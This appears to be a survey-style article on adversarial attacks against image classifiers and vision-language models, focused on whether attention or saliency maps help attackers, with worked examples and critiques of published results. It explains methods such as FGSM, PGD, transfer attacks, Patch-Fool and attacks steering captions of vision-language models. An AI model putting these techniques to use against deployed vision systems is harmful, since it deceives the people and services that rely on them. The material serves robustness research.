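# Adversarial attacks guided by attention maps, and the limits of attention as a measure of importance

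## What are adversarial perturbations and attention maps?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output. In the most familiar examples, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts that a person hardly notices, and a classifier that recognised a dog now outputs "ostrich". An attention map scores the parts of an input by how much a model appears to use them, and is usually shown as a heat map over the image. If the map shows where a model gets its information, an attacker might do best to change those parts of the input. Whether this holds depends on the map and the attack, and the literature uses some of its main terms loosely, especially "attention" and "universal".

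NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies such attacks as "evasion," in which the attacker modifies the inputs to a deployed model. Poisoning is a separate category, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters.

### A change with a budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper on adversarial perturbations. In its formulation, the attacker starts with an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looks for the smallest change $r$, measured by the sum of its squared values, that makes the classifier output $l$ for $x + r$ while keeping every pixel in its legal range.

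Most later work turns this round. It fixes the size of the change in advance and asks how much damage fits inside. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write the general form as

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from $y$. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A targeted attack instead optimizes for a particular wrong output, such as a chosen label or, for an image-captioning model, a chosen caption.

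A toy image helps with the budget. Let it have four patches in a two-by-two grid: a cat's face, the cat's body, some grass, a bit of wall. Each patch holds one grey value between 0 and 255. (All numbers for this image are invented.)

- Under an L-infinity budget of 16, each patch may move by up to 16 grey levels, whatever happens to the others.
- Under an L2 budget of 16, the attacker may move one patch by 16, or all four by 8, since the square root of four times 64 is 16.
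- Under an L0 budget of 1, the attacker may change one patch by any amount and must leave three alone.

The choice of budget determines how useful an attention map is to the attacker. An L0 budget forces the attacker to choose which pixels to change, so any guide to the best patch is valuable. Under L2, changing the wall less leaves more of the budget for the face. Under L-infinity, each pixel has its own allowance that can't be transferred to another, so the cap alone gives no reason to spare any patch. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless treats the L-infinity case as an allocation problem, on the grounds that changes to weakly influential regions add distortion without steering the model. This reasoning has more to do with visibility and the use of a limited number of steps than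 with the cap itself.

Not every attack fits this scheme. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, point out that a visible printed pattern placed in the scene, known as an adversarial patch, falls outside a definition based on small norms. (It has nothing to do with the patches of the toy image.)

### Gradient steps

To find a good perturbation the attacker asks which way the loss moves when each pixel moves. That is the gradient, and the same routine that trains a network computes it. The simplest attack takes one step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which sets the perturbation to

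$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

with $J$ the loss and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Every pixel moves by the full allowance, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient.

Suppose the loss gradients for the four patches are 0.05 (face), −0.01 (body), 0.08 (grass) and −0.02 (wall). With a cap of 16, FGSM changes the patches by +16, −16, +16 and −16, and the loss should rise by about 16 × 0.16, or 2.56. Half of that rise comes from the grass. A region's adversarial sensitivity is the amount by which the attacker's objective changes when that region changes. In this example, the most sensitive patch is the grass, which is not part of the cat. The definitions don't determine whether real images behave this way.

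Small changes do damage because there are so many of them. For a linear model whose $n$ weights have average size $m$, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the cap on the change to each input. With $\epsilon$ fixed, the shift grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 of them. Random noise doesn't add up in this way, because its effects on the output cancel on average. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixels were scaled from 0 to 1. The digits were hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06, computed against the model, reduced its accuracy to zero.

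A one-step attack relies on the gradient at the starting image, which becomes less accurate as the image changes. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient each time, and project the result back into the budget whenever it exceeds it. This is projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. If the finding carries over to larger images, an attacker with full access to a model and permission to change every pixel has little left to gain from an attention map, unless the map makes the change smaller or helps it work on a model the attacker cannot see.

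### Access, surrogates and transfer

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, which fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

Black-box attackers, who lack access to the target model's gradients, have two main options. They can query the target and learn from its answers, or they can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model they control and hope that it also fools the target, which is called transfer. Some attacks combine the two. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained a simple surrogate on the answers to 800 queries and used it to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify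 96.19% and 88.94% of the inputs. Studies of pure transfer don't let the attacker query the target while computing the perturbation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses this threat model.

Attacks usually transfer only partially. Wang and colleagues ran many attacks under the same protocol, using 1,000 images, an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives the success rates of four of these attacks, measured here as the percentage of attacked images that each model misclassified.

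| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten small steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Momentum, corrected by gradients at nearby points (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 |

The plain ten-step attack almost always succeeds on the surrogate but transfers less well to other models than the cruder single-step attack, apparently because it fits the surrogate too closely. Changing only the optimiser, without using an attention map, raises the success rate on the vision transformer from 7.5% to 31.9%. So when a paper introduces an attention map together with a new optimiser or loss, the improvement it reports could come from any of them. Only an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method,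 can show where the gain came from.

Success rates also depend on how success is defined. For a classifier, success may mean causing any wrong label or one specific label, which is much harder. For a model that writes captions, success means that the caption is close enough to the target. Kwak and colleagues use another language model to score the similarity and count a score above 0.5 as success. Papers on defence tend to report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. The other 54% includes images that the model would have misclassified without an attack.

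### Three things called attention

In a transformer, attention is a part of the machinery. The model cuts its input into tokens, which for a vision transformer are image patches, and each layer mixes information between them. Every token produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares a token's query with all the keys and uses the result to weight the values. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

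$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a single query with match scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, softmax gives token $i$ the weight

$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the scores for face, body, grass and wall are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

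The weights are relative because they sum to one. If an attacker alters the face so that its score drops from 2 to 0, the weight on the body more than doubles, to 0.48, even though the body hasn't changed. Each weight is also multiplied by a value vector, so a patch with a large weight and a value vector near zero adds almost nothing to the output. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's predictions. The encoder of the original transformer has six layers with eight heads each, so it computes 48 sets of weights for the same input. A single attention map therefore depends on which layer was chosen and on which heads were chosen or averaged.

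Vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text, allow a second kind of map, based on cross-modal attention from words to image patches. Kwak and colleagues describe a typical way to compute it. They prompt an open model to describe the image. For each content word it generates, they take the attention weights from that word to the image patches in one layer, average them over the heads, and rescale them to sum to one. Then they average over the words. Their default model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produces a map of 24 by 24 patches.

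As a side effect, the rescaling removes information about how much of each word's attention goes to the image, so the final map shows only where in the image that attention falls. Suppose the word "cat" puts 40% of its attention on the image, nearly all of it on the cat's face, and the word "grass" puts only 10% on the image, mostly on the grass. After rescaling, both words count equally, so the map can rate the grass almost as high as the face.

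Researchers compute relevance maps after a model makes a prediction, to attribute that prediction to parts of the input. Papers regularly call these heat maps "attention", but the model doesn't need an attention layer. The two standard techniques date from a time when most image models were convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image and have no queries, keys or attention weights.

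Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, starts from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Each feature map $A^k$ is a coarse grid that records where in the image the filter $k$ responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first work out how much each one matters to the score $y^c$ for a class $c$, by averaging the gradient over the grid's $Z$ cells, where $A^k_p$ is the filter's response in cell $p$:

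$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}$$

They then add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose the network computes two feature maps for the toy image. A fur filter responds with 3, 1, 0 and 0 on face, body, grass and wall, and has weight 2 for the class "cat". An outdoor-texture filter responds with 0, 0, 4 and 1, and has weight −1. The weighted sum is 6, 2, −4, −1, and Grad-CAM displays 6, 2, 0, 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other classes and including them made the maps worse at locating objects. But the grass lowers the cat score, and an attacker might lower it further by strengthening the grass texture. A zero on a Grad-CAM map therefore does not mean that the region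 has no effect on the score. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet, and it changes with the chosen class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works by bookkeeping. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the classifier's output score as a quantity of relevance and pass it back through the network, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same at each stage. The basic rule splits the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

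$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection. If a neuron has relevance 5 and the four patches contributed 6, 3, −1 and 2 to it, they receive 3, 1.5, −0.5 and 1. Negative evidence survives here, unlike in Grad-CAM. But Bach and colleagues are explicit that they define the method by constraints, which more than one solution can satisfy. Two correct implementations can draw different maps of the same prediction.

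In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) use a network's "attention" to mean a heat map produced by a variant of relevance propagation. The networks they attack are convolutional, such as VGG19 and ResNet-50. Evidence about these heat maps does not necessarily apply to the attention weights of a transformer, or vice versa.

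### What an attacker or researcher does with a map

One use of an attention map is to choose where to perturb the input. The attacker computes a map, picks the high-scoring regions, and confines the changes to them. Kwak and colleagues do this with a single map made before the attack begins. One open model supplies the map, an ensemble of other models serves as the surrogate for the gradients, and the target is a further model whose internals the attacker cannot access. The map helps only if it tracks adversarial sensitivity both on the target and on the model that produced it. The informative comparison is between perturbing high-scoring patches and perturbing random or low-scoring ones, with the same optimiser and the same number of patches.

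An attacker can also target the map itself by including it in the objective, for example by penalising relevance for the correct class, and using the gradient to optimise that objective. The perturbation may fall anywhere in the image, including where the map was initially low. Chen and colleagues attack this way, and the fair comparison for their method is an attack that uses an ordinary loss but is otherwise identical. The attacker's aim is still to change the prediction, so an attack that only scatters the map has failed.

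Other papers use the map as evidence that an attack worked, by comparing heat maps from before and after it. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work that cited altered heat maps as a sign of success without including them in the loss. This is the weakest of the uses, because the map should shift after almost any successful attack, including one that never involved attention. Grad-CAM and relevance propagation derive their maps from the class score and the activations behind it, and an attack that changes the prediction has disturbed both. A before-and-after pair is therefore weak evidence unless the paper also shows the maps for an ordinary attack of equal success.

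### Two meanings of "universal"

A perturbation can be universal across models or across images. The four changes computed for the toy cat picture, +8, −8, +8, −8, are universal across models if the altered picture fools a dozen different networks, though each new picture still needs its own perturbation. They are universal across images if adding them to a cat, a bus and a teapot fools one network each time.

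Chen and colleagues use "universal" in their title to mean that the attack works across many networks. Their dataset holds 50,000 altered images, each with its own perturbation, and all 13 networks they tested had error rates above 85% on it. Szegedy and colleagues had already called their examples "somewhat universal" because networks with other settings or other training data also misread many of them. Mądry and colleagues use the word even more loosely, to mean that PGD can stand in for all attacks that rely on gradients, so in their usage it describes a procedure rather than a perturbation.

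The fixed, reusable kind comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They ask for a single vector $v$ that satisfies two conditions, where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the network gives to an image $x$:

$$\lVert v \rVert_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The vector $v$ must be small and change the label of all but a fraction $\delta$ of natural images. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ does not change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest vector that moves the perturbed image across the classifier's decision boundary, then shrinks the total to fit the size limit. With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 grey levels, the resulting vector changed the labels of 93.3% of unseen images on CaffeNet and 78.9% on GoogLeNet.

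Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their perturbations as, to some extent, "doubly universal", meaning universal in both senses. How well a perturbation transfers depends on the network it was computed on. The one computed on VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of five other networks, while the one computed on VGG-F changed 93.7% on VGG-F itself but only 42.1% on VGG-16 and VGG-19.

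## When can perturbing fewer pixels make an attack stronger?

An attacker who perturbs only some of an image's pixels gives up whatever effect perturbing the others could have added. For small perturbations, the gradient shows how large that effect is.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at pixel $i$ and $\delta_i$ the change to that pixel. The loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. Suppose the attacker may touch only the pixels in a region $R$. Under a per-pixel cap of $\epsilon$, the best move is an FGSM step inside $R$. Under an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, the best move is to change each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The gains are

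$$G_\infty(R) = \epsilon \sum_{i \in R} |g_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_2(R) = \epsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i \in R} g_i^2}$$

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives both formulas for the whole image. Restricting the attack to $R$ amounts to setting the gradient to zero everywhere else. The formulas are first-order, meaning they treat the loss as linear near the image. They could be inaccurate for larger changes, though the first-order term dominated in the paper's experiments.

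Neither gain can fall when $R$ grows. For the best attainable loss, this holds even without the approximation. Every perturbation that stays inside $R$ is also a legal perturbation of the whole image, so the highest loss attainable inside $R$ can't exceed the highest attainable with all the pixels. This is true on the attacked model itself, however accurate the attention map is.

Take an image with four regions, A to D, and treat each as a single pixel. (The numbers are again invented.) The gradients are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an attention map gives the regions 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 1$, the loss rises by these amounts:

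| Where the attacker perturbs | Per-pixel cap | L2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 10 | 5.48 |
| A and B | 7 | 5 |
| A, the most sensitive region | 4 | 4 |
| B, the most attended region | 3 | 3 |
| One region at random, on average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Perturbing the attended region works better than perturbing a random one, so the map would look useful in an experiment that made only that comparison. But perturbing the attended region works less well than perturbing A, which the map ranks tied for last, and much less well than perturbing the whole image. Comparing it with a low-attention region is no more decisive by itself, because A and D have the same attention weight, yet perturbing A gains 4 and perturbing D gains 1.

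The loss from perturbing fewer pixels also differs between the two budgets. Dropping C and D reduces the gain by 30% under the cap but only 9% under L2, because an L2 attacker would have perturbed them only slightly anyway.

In *DDSA*, Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a close version of this experiment on ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier. They ranked pixels with Integrated Gradients, a relevance map that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and shrank the perturbed area from 100% of the image to the top 40%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of FGSM fell from 84.36% to 76.06%, and that of 60-step PGD from 99.87% to 98.64%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, 60-step PGD fell from 89.11% to 83.11%. Success fell at every reduction in area, so perturbing the whole image worked best. The map was still a useful guide to which pixels to perturb, because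 at each size the pixels it chose raised the classifier's loss more than random pixels did.

Concentrating a perturbation on fewer pixels cannot raise the maximum loss attainable under an unchanged budget, so when a paper reports that it made an attack stronger, there must be another explanation. The budget may count pixels or patches, the change may be less visible, the optimiser may find a good perturbation more easily, or the perturbation may transfer better to other models.

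### When pixels are the budget

If the attacker may alter only one of the four regions, the first two rows of the table drop out and the problem is to choose the best region. Patch-Fool, an attack that alters a few patches of a vision transformer's input, works under a similar limit. *XSPA* (2026) measures the effect of location in vision-language models. On the same 300 images, with 1,532 pixels to change and the same cap and number of steps, a targeted attack succeeded 94.4% of the time on the most salient pixels and 83.4% of the time on a fixed X-shaped pattern that ignores the image, a difference of 11 percentage points.

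Pixels that best preserve a model's prediction can be harder to exploit than pixels picked by gradients. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a map meant to find the smallest set of pixels sufficient to preserve a model's output. When only the top 10% of pixels were kept and the rest were filled in, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 still gave the original class an average probability of 74.2% with SEAMS, against 51.0% with Integrated Gradients. The order reversed under attack, where PGD restricted to the top 5% of pixels, with changes capped at 8/255, succeeded on 85.2% of images with SEAMS and 98.8% with Integrated Gradients. A second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, showed the same reversal, with attack success rates of 56.5% and 71.8%. The experiment has no random-pixel control, so it doesn't show how much either map improves on choosing pixels at random.

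*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget uses gradient steps to revise its choice of pixels as it runs, rather than relying on a fixed map.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, used 5,000 ImageNet images to measure how many pixels an attack can drop and still succeed. They first ran an ordinary targeted attack and divided each image into cells of 13 by 13 pixels. They then removed the perturbation from one cell at a time and measured how far the true class's score recovered and how far the target class's score dropped. The sum of these two changes is the cell's sensitivity score. Finally, they discarded the lowest-scoring cells, which together held 30% of the total sensitivity, and reran the attack on the rest.

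The results match the four-region example, in that concentrating the change on fewer values added little to its L2 size but required a larger maximum change to any one value. With the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small L2 change that produces the chosen label, the number of altered colour values on a ResNet fell from 268,117 to 21,103. The L2 size rose only from 0.697 to 0.727, and every attack still succeeded. With the iterative version of FGSM, which caps the change to each pixel, the number of altered values fell from 266,031 to 61,055, but the largest change to any one value doubled from 0.017 to 0.035, and 96.7% of attacks succeeded.

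This is good evidence that most of a finished perturbation is redundant, but it is little evidence about attention. The sensitivity scores come from the perturbation itself, so the attacker must complete one attack to learn where to place the next. Xu and colleagues did not use random cells or low-attention regions as controls at equal budget.

### Less visible changes

Perturbing fewer pixels can make an attack harder to see. *CAMERAS* (2021) proposes a finer-grained relevance map and restricts PGD to the map's high-importance regions. With a cap of 12/255, this restriction made the perturbation much less visible and left the fooling rate unchanged.

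The contributing-feature-region attack makes a stronger claim. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, argue that perturbing the regions that support a classification is more effective than perturbing others. Their attack computes a Grad-CAM map $L_y$ for the true class $y$, sets everything below a threshold $\tau$ to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. The result is a soft mask $\tilde{M}$ that multiplies the perturbation, so pixels with higher relevance can change more. The attack then maximises

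$$\frac{-\log S_y}{T} + \frac{\beta}{\lVert \delta \odot \tilde{M} \rVert_2}$$

where $S_y$ is the probability of the true class and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term rewards a wrong answer, and a small $T$, such as 0.1, magnifies it so that the gradient doesn't fade when the model is confident. The second rewards a small perturbation.

The next table compares the attack with two others that perturb the whole image, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-19 on ImageNet. SSIM measures structural similarity to the original image and equals 1 when the images are identical.

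| Dataset and attack | Success (%) | Values changed | L2 | Largest change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 93.18 | 3,060 | 2.85 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 97.44 | 3,072 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, contributing regions | 99.89 | 2,333 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 97.70 | 168,919 | 14.92 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, C&W | 99.33 | 200,256 | 1.13 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
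| ImageNet, contributing regions | 99.80 | 98,431 | 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The contributing-region attack's large advantage over PGD may come from penalising perturbation size rather than from using a map. PGD only caps the size, whereas the contributing-region attack and C&W both penalise it. C&W doesn't use a map, yet its L2 size on ImageNet is smaller than the contributing-region attack's. The region isn't especially small either, since it covers about three quarters of the 3,072 colour values on CIFAR-10. The size limits are also unequal, because the contributing-region attack has no hard cap and its largest changes exceed PGD's on both datasets. The same problem affects the results on adversarially trained models, where Qian and colleagues report 79.00% success against 63.66% for PGD on one ResNet-18.

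Two further experiments come closer to testing the map's effect. In one, Qian and colleagues raised the threshold, which shrank the perturbed region, and found that the attack's success rate didn't change. They inferred that the most relevant pixels decide the classification. But the success rate was already near its maximum, and every version of the attack used the map, since even at a threshold of zero the soft mask weights pixels by their Grad-CAM scores.

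The other experiment blacked out parts of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Erasing everything outside the contributing region lowered accuracy by at most 3%, while erasing the region itself lowered it by at least 60%. This shows that the region contains the evidence for the class. But erasure is a large change that removes the object, and the four-region example showed that a region can matter to the model without being the most sensitive to a small change. The missing control would run the same optimiser, with the same budget, on a random or low-relevance region of the same size. Without it, the best-supported finding is that the attack is hard to see.

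### Easier optimisation

The argument about the best attainable loss assumes that the attacker reaches that loss. Real attacks stop after a few dozen steps and may fall short of it, so an attention map could help by guiding the search in a good direction.

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, isolate this effect with a shared L1 budget, which limits the sum of all absolute changes, and a cap on each pixel's change. Under such a budget, an attack gains more by concentrating its changes. If the four regions share a total change of 4 and none may change by more than 3, spreading it evenly gains 10, while putting 3 on A and 1 on B gains 15. Yet the standard attacks they adapted to this budget spread their changes almost evenly, with about 11% of the total in the most important 10% of locations.

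Their remedy adds a term to the objective that rewards change where a map is above average and penalises change where it is below. The map is the size of the gradient of the true class's score on the clean image, so it measures sensitivity directly. The set of legal perturbations stays the same, so any improvement must come from better search. Across ten combinations of robustly trained models and datasets, the success rate exceeded that of the strongest matched baseline by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points.

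They also ran the controls that most work on this question lacks. These are the success rates, in per cent, on one reference setting for each dataset:

| Map that guides the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Real map, shuffled at random | 14.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Real map, inverted | 14.5 | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| Real map | 19.6 | 37.9 | 36.8 |

A shuffled map, which contains no information about the image, produces between 31% and 43% of the total gain. An uneven spread of changes can therefore help this optimiser even when it ignores the image, though not every uneven spread does. On ImageNet, the inverted map did slightly worse than no map. The rest of the gain depends on putting the changes in the right places. Comparing the guided attack only with the unguided one would have made the whole gain look like an effect of importance.

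Concentrating the perturbation further doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 10.2% to 20.6% as Shirian and Vadaei strengthened the extra term, then fell to 14.7%. The guided perturbations were also more visible than the baselines because the same total change was concentrated on fewer pixels. In *CAMERAS*, perturbations were less visible because the attacker dropped pixels without raising the limit on how much each remaining pixel could change. An attack designed for L1 budgets was still stronger than the guided one, so part of the benefit of guidance comes from compensating for an optimiser poorly suited to the budget.

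*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) provides weaker evidence that perturbing fewer pixels can help. It trains a network to generate perturbations for black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. Among fixed masks, larger ones did better, with success rates of up to 80.86%. A mask that started at the full image and shrank during training reached 88.3%, so gradually restricting the area helped, although a fixed restriction hurt.

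### Transfer and targeted attacks

The arithmetic is least able to rule out a benefit in transfer attacks, because a perturbation with a lower loss on the surrogate can have a higher loss on the target. Perturbing fewer pixels might therefore help if the remaining ones matter to both models. Qian and colleagues suggest that their perturbations transfer for this reason, since different classifiers may rely on similar regions of an object. Their results are mixed. From VGG-16 to ResNet-101, the contributing-region attack succeeded on 64.08% of images, against 51.81% for PGD and 59.56% for C&W. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, it reached 70.68%, below PGD's 75.70%. The attacks also used different losses and perturbation sizes, so neither result isolates the effect of restricting the region.

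The idea of shared regions becomes weaker when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack can succeed just by lowering the true class's score, because any other label will do. A targeted attack must also lift the chosen label above all the rest, or some third label may win. If $z_t$ and $z_y$ are the scores of the target and the true class, the useful direction for moving one past the other is

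$$\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$$

A map for the true class concerns only the second term. The pixels that can raise $z_t$ may lie anywhere.

In one example from Xu and colleagues, an image of a flatworm with "knot" as the target, the largest distortion grew from 0.25 to 1.2 when they restricted the attack to the top 30% of a class activation map (a forerunner of Grad-CAM) for the true class. The unrestricted attack had worked mainly by promoting "knot", and it did so in a different part of the image. Their sensitivity scores support this explanation. When they attacked one picture of a spaniel with "acoustic guitar" and then "desktop computer" as the target, the cells that promoted the target were in different places. But the flatworm is a single case, and they did not try a random region of the same size, which might have increased the distortion just as much.

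*Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the true class's Grad-CAM map to improve targeted transfer, but perturbs the whole image, with a cap of 16/255. The attack cuts out the region that Grad-CAM scores highest, enlarges it to full size, and takes random crops from it. At each step it adds the same perturbation to the original image and to a crop, and pushes both towards the target label. The salient region thus provides extra training data for the perturbation. A second component, weighted feature drop, switches off strongly active channels inside the surrogate so that the perturbation doesn't depend on a few of its features.

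An ablation over four surrogates tested salient crops and feature drop separately and together. Average success was 23.8% with neither, 27.3% with salient crops alone, 30.5% with feature drop alone and 32.8% with both. An earlier method that crops the original image without a saliency map, and also adds a feature-matching term, scored 26.4%. Most of the 3.5-point gain from salient crops may therefore come from cropping itself rather than from the saliency map.

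One control compares regions at an equal budget. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target model, success was 84.4% with crops from the salient region, 62.9% with crops from the whole image and 42.3% with crops from the non-salient region. Crops from the whole image come close to a random-region control. The differences are large, but all 1,600 attacks behind each figure used the same photograph. Repeating the attack shows how much the optimiser's randomness affects the result, but gives almost no evidence about other images. The control also varies where the crops come from, while the perturbation still covers every pixel.

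Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, take the opposite approach and spread the target across the image. They made perturbations on VGG-16 and drew Grad-CAM maps for the target label on several models. VGG-16's high-scoring area covered only 38% of the corresponding area on ResNet-50 and 25% on Inception-v3. An attack concentrated on the surrogate's high-scoring area will therefore often miss the area that another model uses for the target. Their attack divides the image into 16 blocks and, at each step, pushes nine of them separately towards the target label, along with the full image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a standard targeted loss, average transfer to four other models rose from 38.6% to 49.7%, under the same cap of 16 grey levels. Some of that gain may come from optimising over ten inputs per step instead of one. But the overlap between the maps also rose,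 from 38% to 65% on ResNet-50, as would be expected if spreading the target helps the perturbation reach regions that other models use.

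## Are the patches a vision transformer attends to its weakest points?

An attacker who may alter only one patch of an image can use a vision transformer's attention weights to rank the candidates. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) based the attack in *Patch-Fool* on this ranking, and found that the most attended patch is a slightly better target than a random one. They did not test every patch, so their results can't show that the most attended patch is the weakest.

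### How Patch-Fool chooses a patch

Let $a_j^{(l,h,i)}$ be the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. Patch-Fool scores patch $j$ by adding up the attention it receives from all tokens in all heads of one layer:

$$s_j^{(l)} = \sum_{h,i} a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

Suppose a layer has two heads, and the four patches in the earlier toy image give the grass weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 in one head and 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 in the other. These weights add up to a score of 2.2 for the grass. The weights each token gives sum to 1 in each head, so the average score is 2, slightly below the grass's score. The score leaves out the value vectors, so it measures how much attention a patch receives but not what the patch contributes to the output.

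The attack computes the scores on the clean image, in layer 5 by default, and selects the patch with the highest score. It then optimises that patch's pixels for 250 steps, with no limit on how much each can change, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The result is a square of visible noise covering one of the 196 patches in a standard input. Because the limit is on the number of patches changed, this is the kind of attack that a good map should help most.

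### Attention compared with chance

Fu and colleagues tested the selection rule on 2,500 ImageNet images with an ordinary classification loss, changing only how the attack chose its patches. They compared choosing patches by attention, at random, and by gradient saliency, which is the average size of the loss gradient over a patch's pixels. DeiT is a family of vision transformers that comes in tiny (Ti), small (S) and base (B) sizes. ResNet-50 has no attention weights, so only random choice and gradient saliency apply to it. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

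| Model | Patches altered | Random | Gradient saliency | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 1 | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 |
| DeiT-S | 1 | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 |
| DeiT-S | 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| DeiT-B | 1 | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 |
| DeiT-B | 2 | 2.22 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| DeiT-B | 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 31.57 | 24.00 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 9.66 | 6.65 | – |

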